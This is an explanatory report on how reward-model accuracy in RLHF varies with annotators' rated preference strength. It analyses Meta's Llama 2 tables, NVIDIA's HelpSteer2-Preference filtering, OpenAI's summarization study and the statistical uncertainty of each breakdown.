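# Reward model accuracy by rated preference strength

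## What do reward-model accuracy and preference strength measure?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models on human judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train another language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. Because the policy learns from the scores instead of directly from people, the quality of its training depends heavily on how accurate the scores are.

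Researchers usually test a reward model on human comparisons set aside as a test set. The model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the annotator preferred, and its headline accuracy is the single figure for the whole test set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes accuracy as the main way the field currently evaluates reward models. In some datasets, annotators also recorded how much better they found their preferred response, so accuracy can be calculated separately for easy and hard choices.

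### How people make a comparison pair

A comparison pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks the first response, which is therefore labelled "chosen".

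The source of the two responses varies by project. For Llama 2, the family of language models that Meta released in 2023, annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between responses from two variants of the model. Meta also varied the randomness of the sampling to make the responses differ more.

Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Most people can pick the better of two explanations of the sky's colour more easily than they can write a good one. However, the resulting label is only relative. Lambert points out in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen response need not be correct. If both responses are wrong, the annotator has chosen the less bad one.

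### From scores to a probability

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number at the end of the response. The model scores each response in a pair without access to the other.

To train such a model on comparisons, developers need a rule that connects two scores with one choice. Nearly all of them take it from Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model every item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network produces numbers that can be negative, so one writes p as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) then gives

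P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave every probability unchanged. A single score, say 3.2, therefore means nothing without another score to compare it with. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

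Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For one comparison pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the response about Rayleigh scattering scores 2.0 and the vague one scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model in effect predicts that people will prefer the better explanation about 82% of the time. The annotator did prefer it, so the loss is small, about 0.20. If the annotator had picked the vague response, the gap would have been −1.5 and the loss about 1.70. Training on that label would have moved the two scores closer together and, if it went on long enough, reversed their order.

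### How accuracy is counted

These probabilities don't matter for accuracy. A comparison pair counts as correct if r(chosen) is greater than r(rejected), and as wrong otherwise. Accuracy is the number of correct pairs divided by the total number of pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, so the useful range is 50% to 100%. A reward model well below 50% would be systematically scoring the rejected response higher.

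In the example above, the gap of 1.5 counts as one correct pair, as would a gap of 0.01 or 40. Razin and colleagues formally define accuracy by comparing only the sign of the reward model's score gap with the sign of the true gap. Accuracy therefore depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, not on how far apart it scores them.

Reward models with the same accuracy can produce very different score gaps. Suppose two models score the same four comparison pairs, and a positive gap means that the chosen response scored higher. If the first model's gaps are 3.0, 2.0, 0.2 and −0.1 and the second's are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −5.0, both have an accuracy of 75%. But the first model is clearly right on two pairs and narrowly wrong on one, while the second barely separates the responses it ranks correctly and is far off on the remaining pair. The difference shows up in their average training losses,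 which are about 0.38 and 1.73. Some evaluations also report the gaps. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), for example, lists their distribution alongside accuracy among its measures.

Accuracy is cruder than the average score gap, but Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, gives a good reason to keep it. Counting the signs of the gaps is simple and statistically stable, whereas their average can depend heavily on a few extreme values and on the scale of the scores. Li also uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how precisely a sample measures accuracy. If a model is right on 720 of 1,000 independent pairs, its sample accuracy is 72%, and its accuracy in the population from which the pairs came is between 67.7% and 76.3%, with at least 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, 738 pairs are enough to keep the error below 5 points,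 and 4,612 are enough to keep it below 2 points.

These bounds are cautious, but they matter for anyone who splits a test set. If only 150 of the 1,000 pairs belong to one group, the same formula gives a margin of about 11 points either way for that group. Differences of two or three points between small groups are therefore unreliable. A large sample doesn't fix bad labels either, because the inequality covers only random sampling error, and Li lists label noise among the things it leaves out.

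Razin and colleagues define accuracy against a "ground truth reward", an unknown function that is supposed to underlie people's preferences. Test sets contain only the choices of one or a few annotators, so measured accuracy is agreement with those choices. The difference doesn't matter when nearly everyone would choose the same response, but when people would split almost evenly, a reward model can rank the responses correctly and still be marked wrong.

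### Two scales for the strength of a preference

In this report, a strength rating is the annotator's statement of how much better the chosen response is. All the pairs in a dataset that share a rating form a strength level, and the accuracy within one level is the per-level accuracy. Strength ratings usually come from a Likert scale, an ordered scale like the "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" scale used in surveys. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert describes a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version without one, which Anthropic used in its early work on Claude. He adds that the number of points and the presence of a tie are design choices that change the data one collects. MultiPref, the dataset behind the language-model experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025), uses a much coarser scale, on which a preference is either clear or slight.

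Meta's annotators for Llama 2 had to choose one of two responses and then rate it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta measured its reward models' accuracy separately for each rating, and found that it fell steadily from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

The other scale belongs to a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe in detail. Their annotators could call either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, which makes six options, recorded as −3 to 3 without the zero. A seventh option, "neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. There was no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage sitting on the fence and to make annotators look harder at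 small differences. (Several annotators judged each pair, and the dataset combines their ratings into one.)

Both scales are ordinal, so a pair rated 3 need not differ three times as much in quality as a pair rated 1. Most reward models are trained without the strength ratings. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected" labels before training, though some training losses use the ratings.

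### What the words mean to an annotator

Wang and colleagues published their annotation guidelines, which explain what ratings like "slightly better" mean. Annotators were to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. "Slightly better" is for responses that are about equally appropriate, where the difference is minor or a matter of taste. The two should not differ in correctness or in how well they follow the instructions. "Much better" is for a significant difference, such as when only one response is correct or only one follows all the instructions. Major differences in readability can also justify this rating.

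The example for "slightly better" is a prompt about photosynthesis and how light intensity affects it. Both responses are correct. The chosen one presents the stages of the process in a numbered list and adds some facts, while the rejected one covers the same material in three short paragraphs. A reader in a hurry might well prefer the rejected response because it is shorter.

In the example rated "much better", the prompt asks for a list of four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, labelled with lower-case letters starting from D. The chosen response does this, and suggests planting trees and growing algae. The rejected response uses capital letters and recommends physical exercise, claiming that faster respiration releases more oxygen, when respiration consumes it. Hardly anyone who read both carefully would choose the rejected response.

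Neighbouring levels are much less distinct than these two cases suggest. Under the guidelines, a minor difference in clarity or formatting makes a response "slightly better", but if both responses are correct and follow the instructions and one is clearer or better formatted, it is "better". Which rating applies depends on what the annotator regards as minor. The guidelines' example of "better" is a pair of short paragraphs on renewable energy, with the tentative justification that one "could consider" the chosen response better because it says more about the transition to renewables. An annotator could reasonably swap the ratings of this pair and the photosynthesis pair. Contrasts between the top and bottom of the scale are therefore safer to interpret than contrasts between adjacent levels.

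Under the guidelines, annotators should prefer the shorter of two responses that are equal in all other respects. Some "slightly better" labels may therefore reflect only this rule, rather than a difference in quality that the annotator could see. A reward model that favors fuller answers would get these pairs wrong, but it is not obvious that this is a mistake about quality.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the preference ratings reflect more than the annotator's mood. Annotators scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale before stating a preference, and the difference between the two scores correlates strongly with the rated preference (Pearson's R = 0.90). The difference was 3 or 4 points for 93.4% of strong preferences and one point for 58.0% of slight ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the scores and preferences came from the same annotation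 task, and an annotator who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 1 is unlikely to call the first only slightly better.

A strength rating is one person's view of the size of a difference, not a forecast of how many other people would agree. A person can feel strongly about a choice that half of the others would reverse. The Bradley-Terry probability does describe agreement, at least if the judge is thought of as drawn at random from a crowd, so 82% means that about four in five people would choose A. *ResponseRank* treats the annotator's stated strength and the agreement among the four annotations of each pair as separate signals. The two probably go together most of the time, but how closely is an empirical question.

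### Equal words at unequal levels

The pairs at the top of a strength scale are the clear pairs, and those with a rating of "slightly" or "negligibly" better are the close pairs. Side by side, the two scales look like this:

| Place on the scale | Llama 2 | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | significantly better | much better |
| Second | better | better |
| Third | slightly better | slightly better |
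| Fourth | negligibly better / unsure | (no such level) |
| Outside the scale | (no such option) | neither response is valid |

"Slightly better" is the lowest level in HelpSteer2-Preference but the second lowest in Llama 2, which has "negligibly better / unsure" below it. An annotator who can barely tell two responses apart would choose that lowest level on Llama 2's scale but has to choose "slightly better" on HelpSteer2-Preference's. HelpSteer2-Preference's "slightly better" pairs therefore include more near-ties, and a reward model should, all else being equal, do worse on them than on Llama 2's. It is fairer to compare them with Llama 2's two lowest levels combined.

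Even that is not exact, because "negligibly better / unsure" combines a judgment about the responses with the annotator's own uncertainty. An annotator without the training to check two conflicting proofs may be unsure which is right, even if one is sound and the other worthless. That pair would get the lowest rating on Meta's scale, the same as a pair of near-identical responses, while an expert would have given it the highest. Pairs of bad answers are also hard to rate. The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference give the example of a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, with 8 pm and 10 pm as the two responses. The right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. NVIDIA's annotators could reject both responses, and Wang and colleagues left such ratings out of the data. Meta's annotators had to choose a winner, most likely with the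 lowest rating, and the pair then counts towards accuracy like any other.

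## What did Llama 2 find when it split accuracy by strength?

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is the reference case for accuracy by strength level. It includes a table showing the accuracy of two of Meta's reward models at each of the four levels, on two test sets. The figures are best read as a record of one large project in 2023, since newer models may do better at every level.

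### The data and the two reward models

Meta's annotators judged 1,418,091 comparison pairs in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 pairs in the first to 249,356 in the last because Meta kept adding annotators and they became quicker with practice. Meta could also train on about 1.5 million pairs from seven public datasets. Meta's own conversations averaged 3.9 turns, and the reward model took the earlier turns as input when scoring a response.

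The weekly rhythm had a practical purpose. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chat model it judges starts to write differently, so Meta gathered fresh pairs with the latest version before each new round of training. (As the responses improved, annotators rated a growing share of the pairs "negligibly better / unsure".)

Meta collected helpfulness and safety judgments separately because the two can conflict. Detailed bomb-making instructions, for example, might help the person who asked but would break the safety guidelines. For the safety data, annotators followed separate guidelines and focused on adversarial prompts, which try to provoke an unsafe answer. Meta then trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

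Each model also trained on some of the other's data. The helpfulness model trained on all the helpfulness pairs, plus equal parts of the safety data and the public datasets. The safety model trained on all the safety pairs and a public Anthropic harmlessness dataset, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mixture.

The helpfulness and safety reward models can give the same response very different scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A step-by-step explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works and how its masterminds set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to explain how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Touvron and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the conflict, so the examples don't indicate how common it is.

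Meta held out 1,000 examples from every batch and pooled them into a helpfulness test set and a safety test set. Both sets therefore include responses from the weak chat models of the first weeks and the much better ones at the end.

### Accuracy at each level

These are the results, in percent:

| Test set | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
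|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

The last column is the overall accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs at each level. The lower levels evidently contain many of the pairs, because the safety model's overall accuracy on the safety set is below the plain mean of its four levels, which is 72.9%.

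On its own test set, each Llama 2 reward model is near chance only on pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better / unsure", the lowest level of the scale. The safety model gets 55.3% of these pairs right and the helpfulness model 54.7%. On "slightly better" pairs, accuracy is 65.7% for the safety model and 60.9% for the helpfulness model, which is modest but clearly better than guessing. Both levels count as close pairs, so a single accuracy figure for close pairs would hide this difference.

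The summary also overstates accuracy on clear pairs, at least for helpfulness. The helpfulness model misranked 19.3% of the helpfulness pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response significantly better. The safety model misranked 5.7% of the safety pairs with that rating.

The Llama 2 paper describes the decline as gradual, and accuracy does fall at every step, but about half of the fall comes at the first step, between "significantly better" and "better". The safety model loses 39.0 points between the top and the bottom of the safety set, 18.0 of them at that step. The helpfulness model loses 26.0 points on its own set, 13.2 of them at that step. Much of the fall therefore happens before the near-ties, among pairs with a difference that annotators still found substantial.

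Meta's pairs seem to have been hard for every model, which may explain why its reward models had overall accuracies of only 63% and 65% after training on over a million comparisons. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored 58.6% on the helpfulness set and 58.1% on the safety set. It had the advantage of seeing both responses at once, but it hadn't been trained on Meta's data. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project scored 53.8% and 53.4%. The same Meta helpfulness model scored higher on other datasets, with 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 80.0% on a Stanford dataset of preferences from online forums.

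### Two reward models on the same pairs

The helpfulness test set is the most informative part of the table because it lets readers compare a reward model trained mainly for helpfulness with one trained mainly for something else. Meta tested both models on the same responses and labels, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the models.

The helpfulness model's lead over the mismatched safety model shrinks as the preference weakens, from 16.1 points on "significantly better" pairs to 10.0 on "better", 7.1 on "slightly better" and 2.5 on "negligibly better / unsure". From the strongest rating to the weakest, the helpfulness model's accuracy falls by 26.0 points and the safety model's by only 12.4.

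Accuracy rises with the strength rating only if the model responds to the qualities that annotators were rating. The safety model does so only in part, so its flatter profile is not a sign of robustness. A model that scored responses at random would have a completely flat profile, with 50% accuracy at every level. For example, an annotator may rate a full and correct answer as significantly more helpful than a vague one, while a model trained to spot unsafe content gives them similar scores.

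The safety model loses the most accuracy on clear pairs partly because the helpfulness model is furthest above chance there. From the strongest preferences to the weakest, the helpfulness model scores 30.7, 17.5, 10.9 and 4.7 points above the 50% expected by chance, and the safety model scores 14.6, 7.5, 3.8 and 2.2 points above it. The safety model therefore keeps 48%, 43%, 35% and 47% of the helpfulness model's lead, so the mismatch removes somewhat more than half of the advantage over guessing at every level.

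Clear pairs distinguish a suitable reward model from an unsuitable one far better than close pairs do. The overall accuracy gap between the two models is 7.0 points, less than half the gap on clear pairs. Someone who tested them only on the lowest strength level would have found 54.7% against 52.2%, and might have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

On the safety test set, the helpfulness model is the mismatched one, but it does much better than the safety model did on helpfulness. It trails by only 4.4 points on the clearest pairs, and the gap again shrinks as the pairs get closer, to 3.1, 1.9 and 0.8 points. Touvron and colleagues attribute each model's advantage in its own domain to the tension between helpfulness and safety, which may make it harder for one model to learn both. That doesn't explain why the safety model falls so much further behind outside its domain than the helpfulness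 model does. The training mixtures are a more likely reason, since the helpfulness model was trained on a good deal of safety data and the safety model on little helpfulness data. This is a guess, because Meta didn't test it by varying the mixtures and reporting accuracy by level.

The helpfulness model also ranks pairs rated "significantly better" more accurately in the safety set than in its own domain (89.9% against 80.7%), although its overall accuracy is almost identical on the two sets (62.8% and 63.2%). The safety pairs with this rating must be easier to rank, perhaps because many of them set a refusal beside a harmful answer. A separate split by safe and unsafe responses is consistent with this. Pairs rated "significantly better" can therefore differ in difficulty between datasets, even when the data comes from one company and uses one set of labels.

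### Meta's explanation and the missing agreement rates

Touvron and colleagues expected accuracy to fall on similar responses because annotators' judgments are subjective and rest on nuanced details. No reward model can predict every label if annotators disagree because their tastes differ, but a better model could learn to notice a subtle detail that annotators consistently notice, such as a small error in the third step of a recipe. The accuracy of Meta's reward models was still rising with model size and the amount of data, so a better model could avoid at least some of the errors.

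Touvron and colleagues add that annotators also agree more often on distinct pairs than on similar ones, as one would expect if subjectivity played a role. But they don't report an agreement rate for any of the four levels, so readers can't tell how close 54.7% or 80.7% is to the best possible result.

The closest evidence in the paper comes from a separate evaluation of finished chat models, in which three annotators compared each pair of responses on a seven-point scale. Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The values ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the two models being compared. Agreement was lower when the models had similar win rates, as with the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT, and higher when one model was clearly stronger. This supports the general claim, but each value is an average over thousands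 of responses from two models, so it can't be converted into an agreement rate for pairs that one annotator rated "slightly better".

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a later study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, measured agreement by preference strength directly. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their own pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response on 34 of the 46 pairs they had first rated "much better" (73.9%) and on 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly better" (58.6%). Differences in taste between annotators can't explain the changed answers, because each participant was compared only with their own earlier choices. Unlike Meta's annotators, participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer would count as a failure to repeat the choice. The 15-point gap is suggestive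 at best, because with so few pairs its standard error is about 11 points.

A much larger sample comes from HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA preference dataset with the same six strength ratings as HelpSteer2-Preference. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) set aside one annotator's vote at a time and checked whether it matched the others. When the others' ratings averaged between 1 and 1.5, the remaining vote agreed in 96.35% of 3,236 cases. Above 1.5, it agreed in all 3,929. The direction matches Meta's remark, but the rates are weak evidence about ordinary close pairs, because the paper counted a vote only if all the other annotators had chosen the same response, which removes many of the pairs on which people were divided.

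So Meta's claim that agreement rises with preference strength is credible, but the size of the rise in Meta's own data is unknown. Meta's later handling of preference data suggests that it saw limited value in the lower levels. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators still used a four-level scale, but the lowest level was now "marginally better", with no mention of being unsure. Meta trained its reward models only on pairs from the top two levels.

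### Missing pair counts and the size of chance differences

The table also lacks error bars and the number of pairs at each level. Fourteen batches of 1,000 examples make 14,000, but the paper doesn't specify whether each domain had its own 1,000 per batch or the two domains shared them. Either way, some of the four levels could contain 1,000 pairs or fewer.

One can still estimate how much the figures might vary by chance. If a model gets a share p of n independent pairs right, the binomial standard error of its accuracy is

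standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 60%, this is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. In roughly 95% of such samples, the measured accuracy would lie within two standard errors, or 3 points, of the value for the whole population of pairs. (The Hoeffding margin for 1,000 pairs is wider, at 4.3 points, because it allows for the worst case.)

The next table shows how far accuracy on the helpfulness test set falls from one level to the next, in percentage points, with the standard error of each fall in brackets. Both accuracies are uncertain, so the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Assuming every level holds 1,000 pairs, this is about 2.2 points for accuracies near 60%.

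| Step down the scale | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better to better | 13.2 (1.9) | 7.1 (2.2) |
| Better to slightly better | 6.6 (2.1) | 3.7 (2.2) |
| Slightly better to negligibly better / unsure | 6.2 (2.2) | 1.6 (2.2) |

The helpfulness model's accuracy falls by more than two standard errors at each of the three steps down in preference strength, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the drops. For the safety model, only the first drop is that large. The other two could be noise, and so could its 52.2% accuracy on the weakest preferences, which is only 1.4 standard errors above guessing. On the weakest preferences in its own test set, each model scores about three standard errors above 50%, so each is probably slightly more accurate than guessing.

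These conclusions depend on the assumed number of pairs. With 4,000 pairs per level, the standard errors would halve, and the safety model's middle step would be distinguishable from noise. With 250, the standard errors would double, and the helpfulness model's two smaller steps would no longer be clearly distinguishable from noise individually, although its overall fall of 26 points still would be.

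The same check applies to the gaps between the two reward models. At 1,000 pairs per level, the leads of 16.1, 10.0 and 7.1 points on the helpfulness set exceed two standard errors, but the lead of 2.5 points does not. On the safety set, only the 4.4-point lead on clear pairs exceeds two standard errors. Differences of about a point, like most of those in Meta's comparison of training losses, need even more caution, because retraining the same model with a different random seed might also shift the results a little.

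This check is rougher for comparing two models than for comparing two levels, because it treats the models' results as separate samples even though both models scored the same pairs. Pairs that both models got right or both got wrong don't contribute to the gap, so if the models were usually right or wrong on the same pairs, even a 2.5-point difference could be reliable. Checking this would require the number of pairs in each level and the number that exactly one model got right.

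## Do other datasets and models show the same pattern?

Other work supports the Llama 2 result, but mostly indirectly. Several projects asked annotators how strongly they preferred a response and used the answers to clean, select or weight their data, but reported reward-model accuracy only as an average. HelpSteer2-Preference is well suited to a second test because NVIDIA released its strength ratings publicly. However, because of how NVIDIA processed the ratings, "slightly better" doesn't mean the same thing as it does in Meta's data.

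### From several annotators to one label

NVIDIA's contractor, Scale AI, had three to five annotators independently rate each comparison pair. Wang and colleagues then averaged the three ratings closest to one another and rounded the result to a whole number. On the scale from −3 to 3, ratings of 1, 1 and 2 average 1.33, so the pair counts as "slightly better". This method keeps an outlier from distorting the average. Under 10% of the pairs had fewer than three usable ratings, because annotators had skipped them or judged both responses invalid.

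Wang and colleagues then dropped any pair whose three closest ratings spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the pairs. Their example is a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3, which fails because the closest three ratings (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, about 22% of the remaining pairs, because such weak preferences might add noise to training. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs, including 352 held out for validation.

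Together, these rules ensure that whenever a remaining pair has three ratings, those three annotators all chose the same response. The scale had no zero, so three ratings that lie within two points of one another but don't all favour the same response must be a mixture of −1 and 1, since −2 and 1 are already three points apart. Their average is 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to zero, so the pair drops out.

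The same arithmetic limits which ratings can produce each level. A pair counts as "slightly better" only if the three ratings are 1, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 2, and as "much better" only if they are 3, 3, 3 or 2, 3, 3. For both of these levels, at least two of the three annotators must have chosen that exact rating. A pair can count as "better" even if no annotator chose that rating, because ratings of 1, 1 and 3 average 1.67.

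Three annotators can agree even when the full group is split. If five annotators give ratings of 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, the two negative ratings are dropped and the pair counts as "slightly better", although the vote was three to two. With five annotators, at least three always choose the same response, so the filter does little to remove close votes.

The next table shows how much this matters if every annotator rates one response or the other "slightly better". It gives how often a pair is kept when people are evenly split on it, and how often the final label matches the majority preference when 60% of people share that preference. The majority preference is the response most people would choose if very many judged the pair.

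| Annotators | Evenly split pairs that survive | Labels that match a 60% majority |
|---|---|---|
| One, with no filter | 100% | 60% |
| Three | 25% | 77% |
| Four | 62.5% | 73% |
| Five | 100% | 68% |

The labels are always better than a single annotator's choice, but adding annotators makes the remaining labels less reliable because more of the contested pairs remain. Requiring all five annotators to agree would have the opposite effect. The "slightly better" level in HelpSteer2-Preference is therefore much less noisy than its counterpart in Llama 2, but it still contains some near-ties.

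NVIDIA's dataset has no "negligibly better" level, which should lower accuracy on its "slightly better" pairs, but the filter removes many of the near-ties, which should raise it. A reward model could therefore do better on NVIDIA's "slightly better" pairs than Meta's models did on theirs without being a better model.

The filter can't reliably catch noise from the order in which annotators saw the responses. Before dropping ties, Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The imbalance was largest among slight preferences, which favored the second response in 18.5% of all pairs and the first in 14.8%. The average rating over the whole dataset, 0.0649, implies that the "much better" ratings were split almost evenly between the two responses.

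Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Stronger language models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured whatever they read last. If stronger models were the main cause, the imbalance should be at least as large among the "much better" ratings. Instead it is concentrated in slight preferences, which fits reading order better. A reward model isn't given the reading order, so it can't learn to predict labels that depend on it. The effect is small, though, since the second response won only about 56% of the slight preferences.

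### How precise could a breakdown be?

Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, and the best scored 94.1%. That score doesn't measure the model's accuracy on "slightly better" and "much better" pairs from their own dataset. Anyone measuring that with the 352 validation pairs would need to know how many pairs are at each level.

The published figures are enough to estimate this. Slight preferences make up 33.3% of the dataset before the ties are removed, and preferences of any strength make up 78.1%. Slight preferences are therefore about 43% of the final pairs. The other 44.8% is split between "better" and "much better", and the standard deviation of the ratings, 1.72, determines the split. Because the mean is close to zero, the squared standard deviation is nearly equal to the average squared rating:

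1.72² ≈ 0.333 × 1² + (0.448 − m) × 2² + m × 3²,

where m is the share of "much better" pairs. Solving for m gives about 17%, which leaves 28% for "better". Without the ties, the three levels hold roughly 43%, 36% and 21% of the pairs.

If the validation set has the same proportions, it contains about 150 "slightly better" pairs, 127 "better" and 75 "much better". At an accuracy of 65%, the standard error for 150 pairs is

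√(0.65 × 0.35 / 150) ≈ 3.9 percentage points.

The standard error is about 3.5 points for 75 pairs at 90% accuracy, and about 5.2 points for the difference between the two levels. The validation set is therefore large enough to confirm a 26-point drop in accuracy between the strongest and weakest preferences, as with Llama 2's helpfulness model. It is too small to show whether accuracy drops by six points between two neighbouring levels.

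A reward model that hadn't trained on any of this data would allow a much more precise test, because it could be run on all 7,118 pairs. About 3,000 of those are rated "slightly better", which would reduce the standard error for that rating to less than one percentage point.

### What predictions of strength reveal

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's strength ratings to predict the rating as well as the choice. The model still gives each response a score, but training also sets cut-off points for the gap between two scores. A gap near zero counts as a tie, a somewhat larger one as "slightly better", and so on up to "much better".

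They tested the model on 448 held-out pairs. This test set seems to include the ties that Wang and colleagues dropped, since removing 22% of 448 pairs leaves about 350. The model predicted the exact rating for 29.7% of the pairs and came within one level for 72.5% and within two for 92.9%. On average it was off by 1.060 levels.

These results are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Assuming the usual proportions of each rating, a program that always answered "tie" would be exactly right on about 22% of the pairs, within one level on 55% and within two on 83%. The reward model does better on all three measures but often misjudges preference strength.

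The figures are more informative about the direction of the model's errors on clear pairs. With 448 pairs, the percentages correspond to 133 exact predictions, 192 that were off by one level, 91 off by two and 32 off by three or more. If the last 32 were all off by exactly three, the errors would add up to 470 levels. The published average implies a total of 475, which is only five more, so at most five predictions can have been off by four levels or more.

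If the model predicts that annotators would prefer the wrong response in a "much better" pair, its prediction is off by at least four levels, since the correct rating is 3 and the prediction is −1 or lower. The test set should contain about 75 "much better" pairs, so the model misranked at most about 7% of them. Llama 2's helpfulness model misranked 19.3% of the pairs at the top of its scale.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the 7% leaves out one kind of mistake. The new model may have scored the rejected response slightly higher in some "much better" pairs that it classed as ties. Ordinary accuracy would count those pairs, up to 27 of them, as wrong. But five is the most reversals there could be, and there may be none.

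No similar calculation works for the "slightly better" pairs. Reversing one of them is an error of two levels, and so is mistaking a "much better" pair for a "slightly better" one. The 91 predictions that were off by two could be any mixture of these two errors. Afsharrad and colleagues' results are therefore consistent with high accuracy on clear pairs, but they don't show how far accuracy falls on close ones.

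Afsharrad and colleagues also trained a model on HelpSteer3. On held-out pairs, it predicted the exact rating about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. These results don't necessarily show that the model is better at predicting preference strength, because exact predictions are easier when one or two ratings are especially common or the labels are more consistent.

### Confident labels and difficult pairs at OpenAI

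OpenAI collected ratings close to preference strength three years before Llama 2. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare two summaries of a Reddit post and rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. Confidence differs slightly from strength, because someone may be certain that a summary is better for correcting one wrong date and still consider the difference small. But near-ties should fall at the low end of either scale.

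Most pairs had only one annotator, and the researchers allowed for differences in how annotators used the nine-point scale. For each annotator, they estimated a confidence threshold above which the labels would agree with the researchers' own judgments 80% of the time on average. Agreement across the whole training set was about 73%. The researchers used only the labels above these thresholds to choose among several trained reward models.

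The main results of this work don't include accuracy by confidence, but personal thresholds could also affect the Llama 2 results, because Meta's table pools ratings from many annotators. If a cautious annotator says "better" where a bolder one says "significantly better", equally difficult pairs get different ratings, and the levels become more alike in difficulty. If the annotators had been better calibrated, accuracy might have fallen even more steeply from the top level to the bottom.

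Stiennon and colleagues measured accuracy on different kinds of summary pairs, and it varied widely. In the easiest test, each pair contained a human-written summary and a copy with the people's roles swapped. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. In another test, annotators made small edits to improve a summary. The same model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84.1%.

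Accuracy was much lower on pairs without a planted difference. The model agreed with annotators on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, a kind of text it hadn't trained on. Annotators agreed with one another on 66.9% of them. When both summaries came from policies trained with human feedback, which tend to write good summaries, accuracy was about 62%.

The range from 97% to 62% resembles the fall in Llama 2's safety table and probably has a similar explanation. The model agrees with people less often as the difference between two summaries becomes less obvious. But the tests also differ in subject matter and in how the correct answer was determined, so they can't replace a split of one test set by preference strength.

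A larger model reduced errors most, in relative terms, where the difference between the two options was clear. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters cut the error rate on swapped roles from 7.1% to 2.8%, a reduction of about 60%. On the news summaries, the error rate fell from 37.6% to 33.5%, a reduction of about a tenth. Both drops were about four percentage points.

Some pairs that look easy to people were difficult for the reward models. One test compared the title of a Reddit post with the same title written twice. Repeating a title adds nothing, but the larger model scored the single title higher only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller one. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the edited version higher in 62.6% of cases, while people preferred it in 76.4%.

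A preference for length could explain both results. The general rule that clear pairs are easy for reward models describes averages over responses that language models and people normally write, but a reward model with a particular bias, such as this one, can fail on pairs that hardly any annotator would find difficult.

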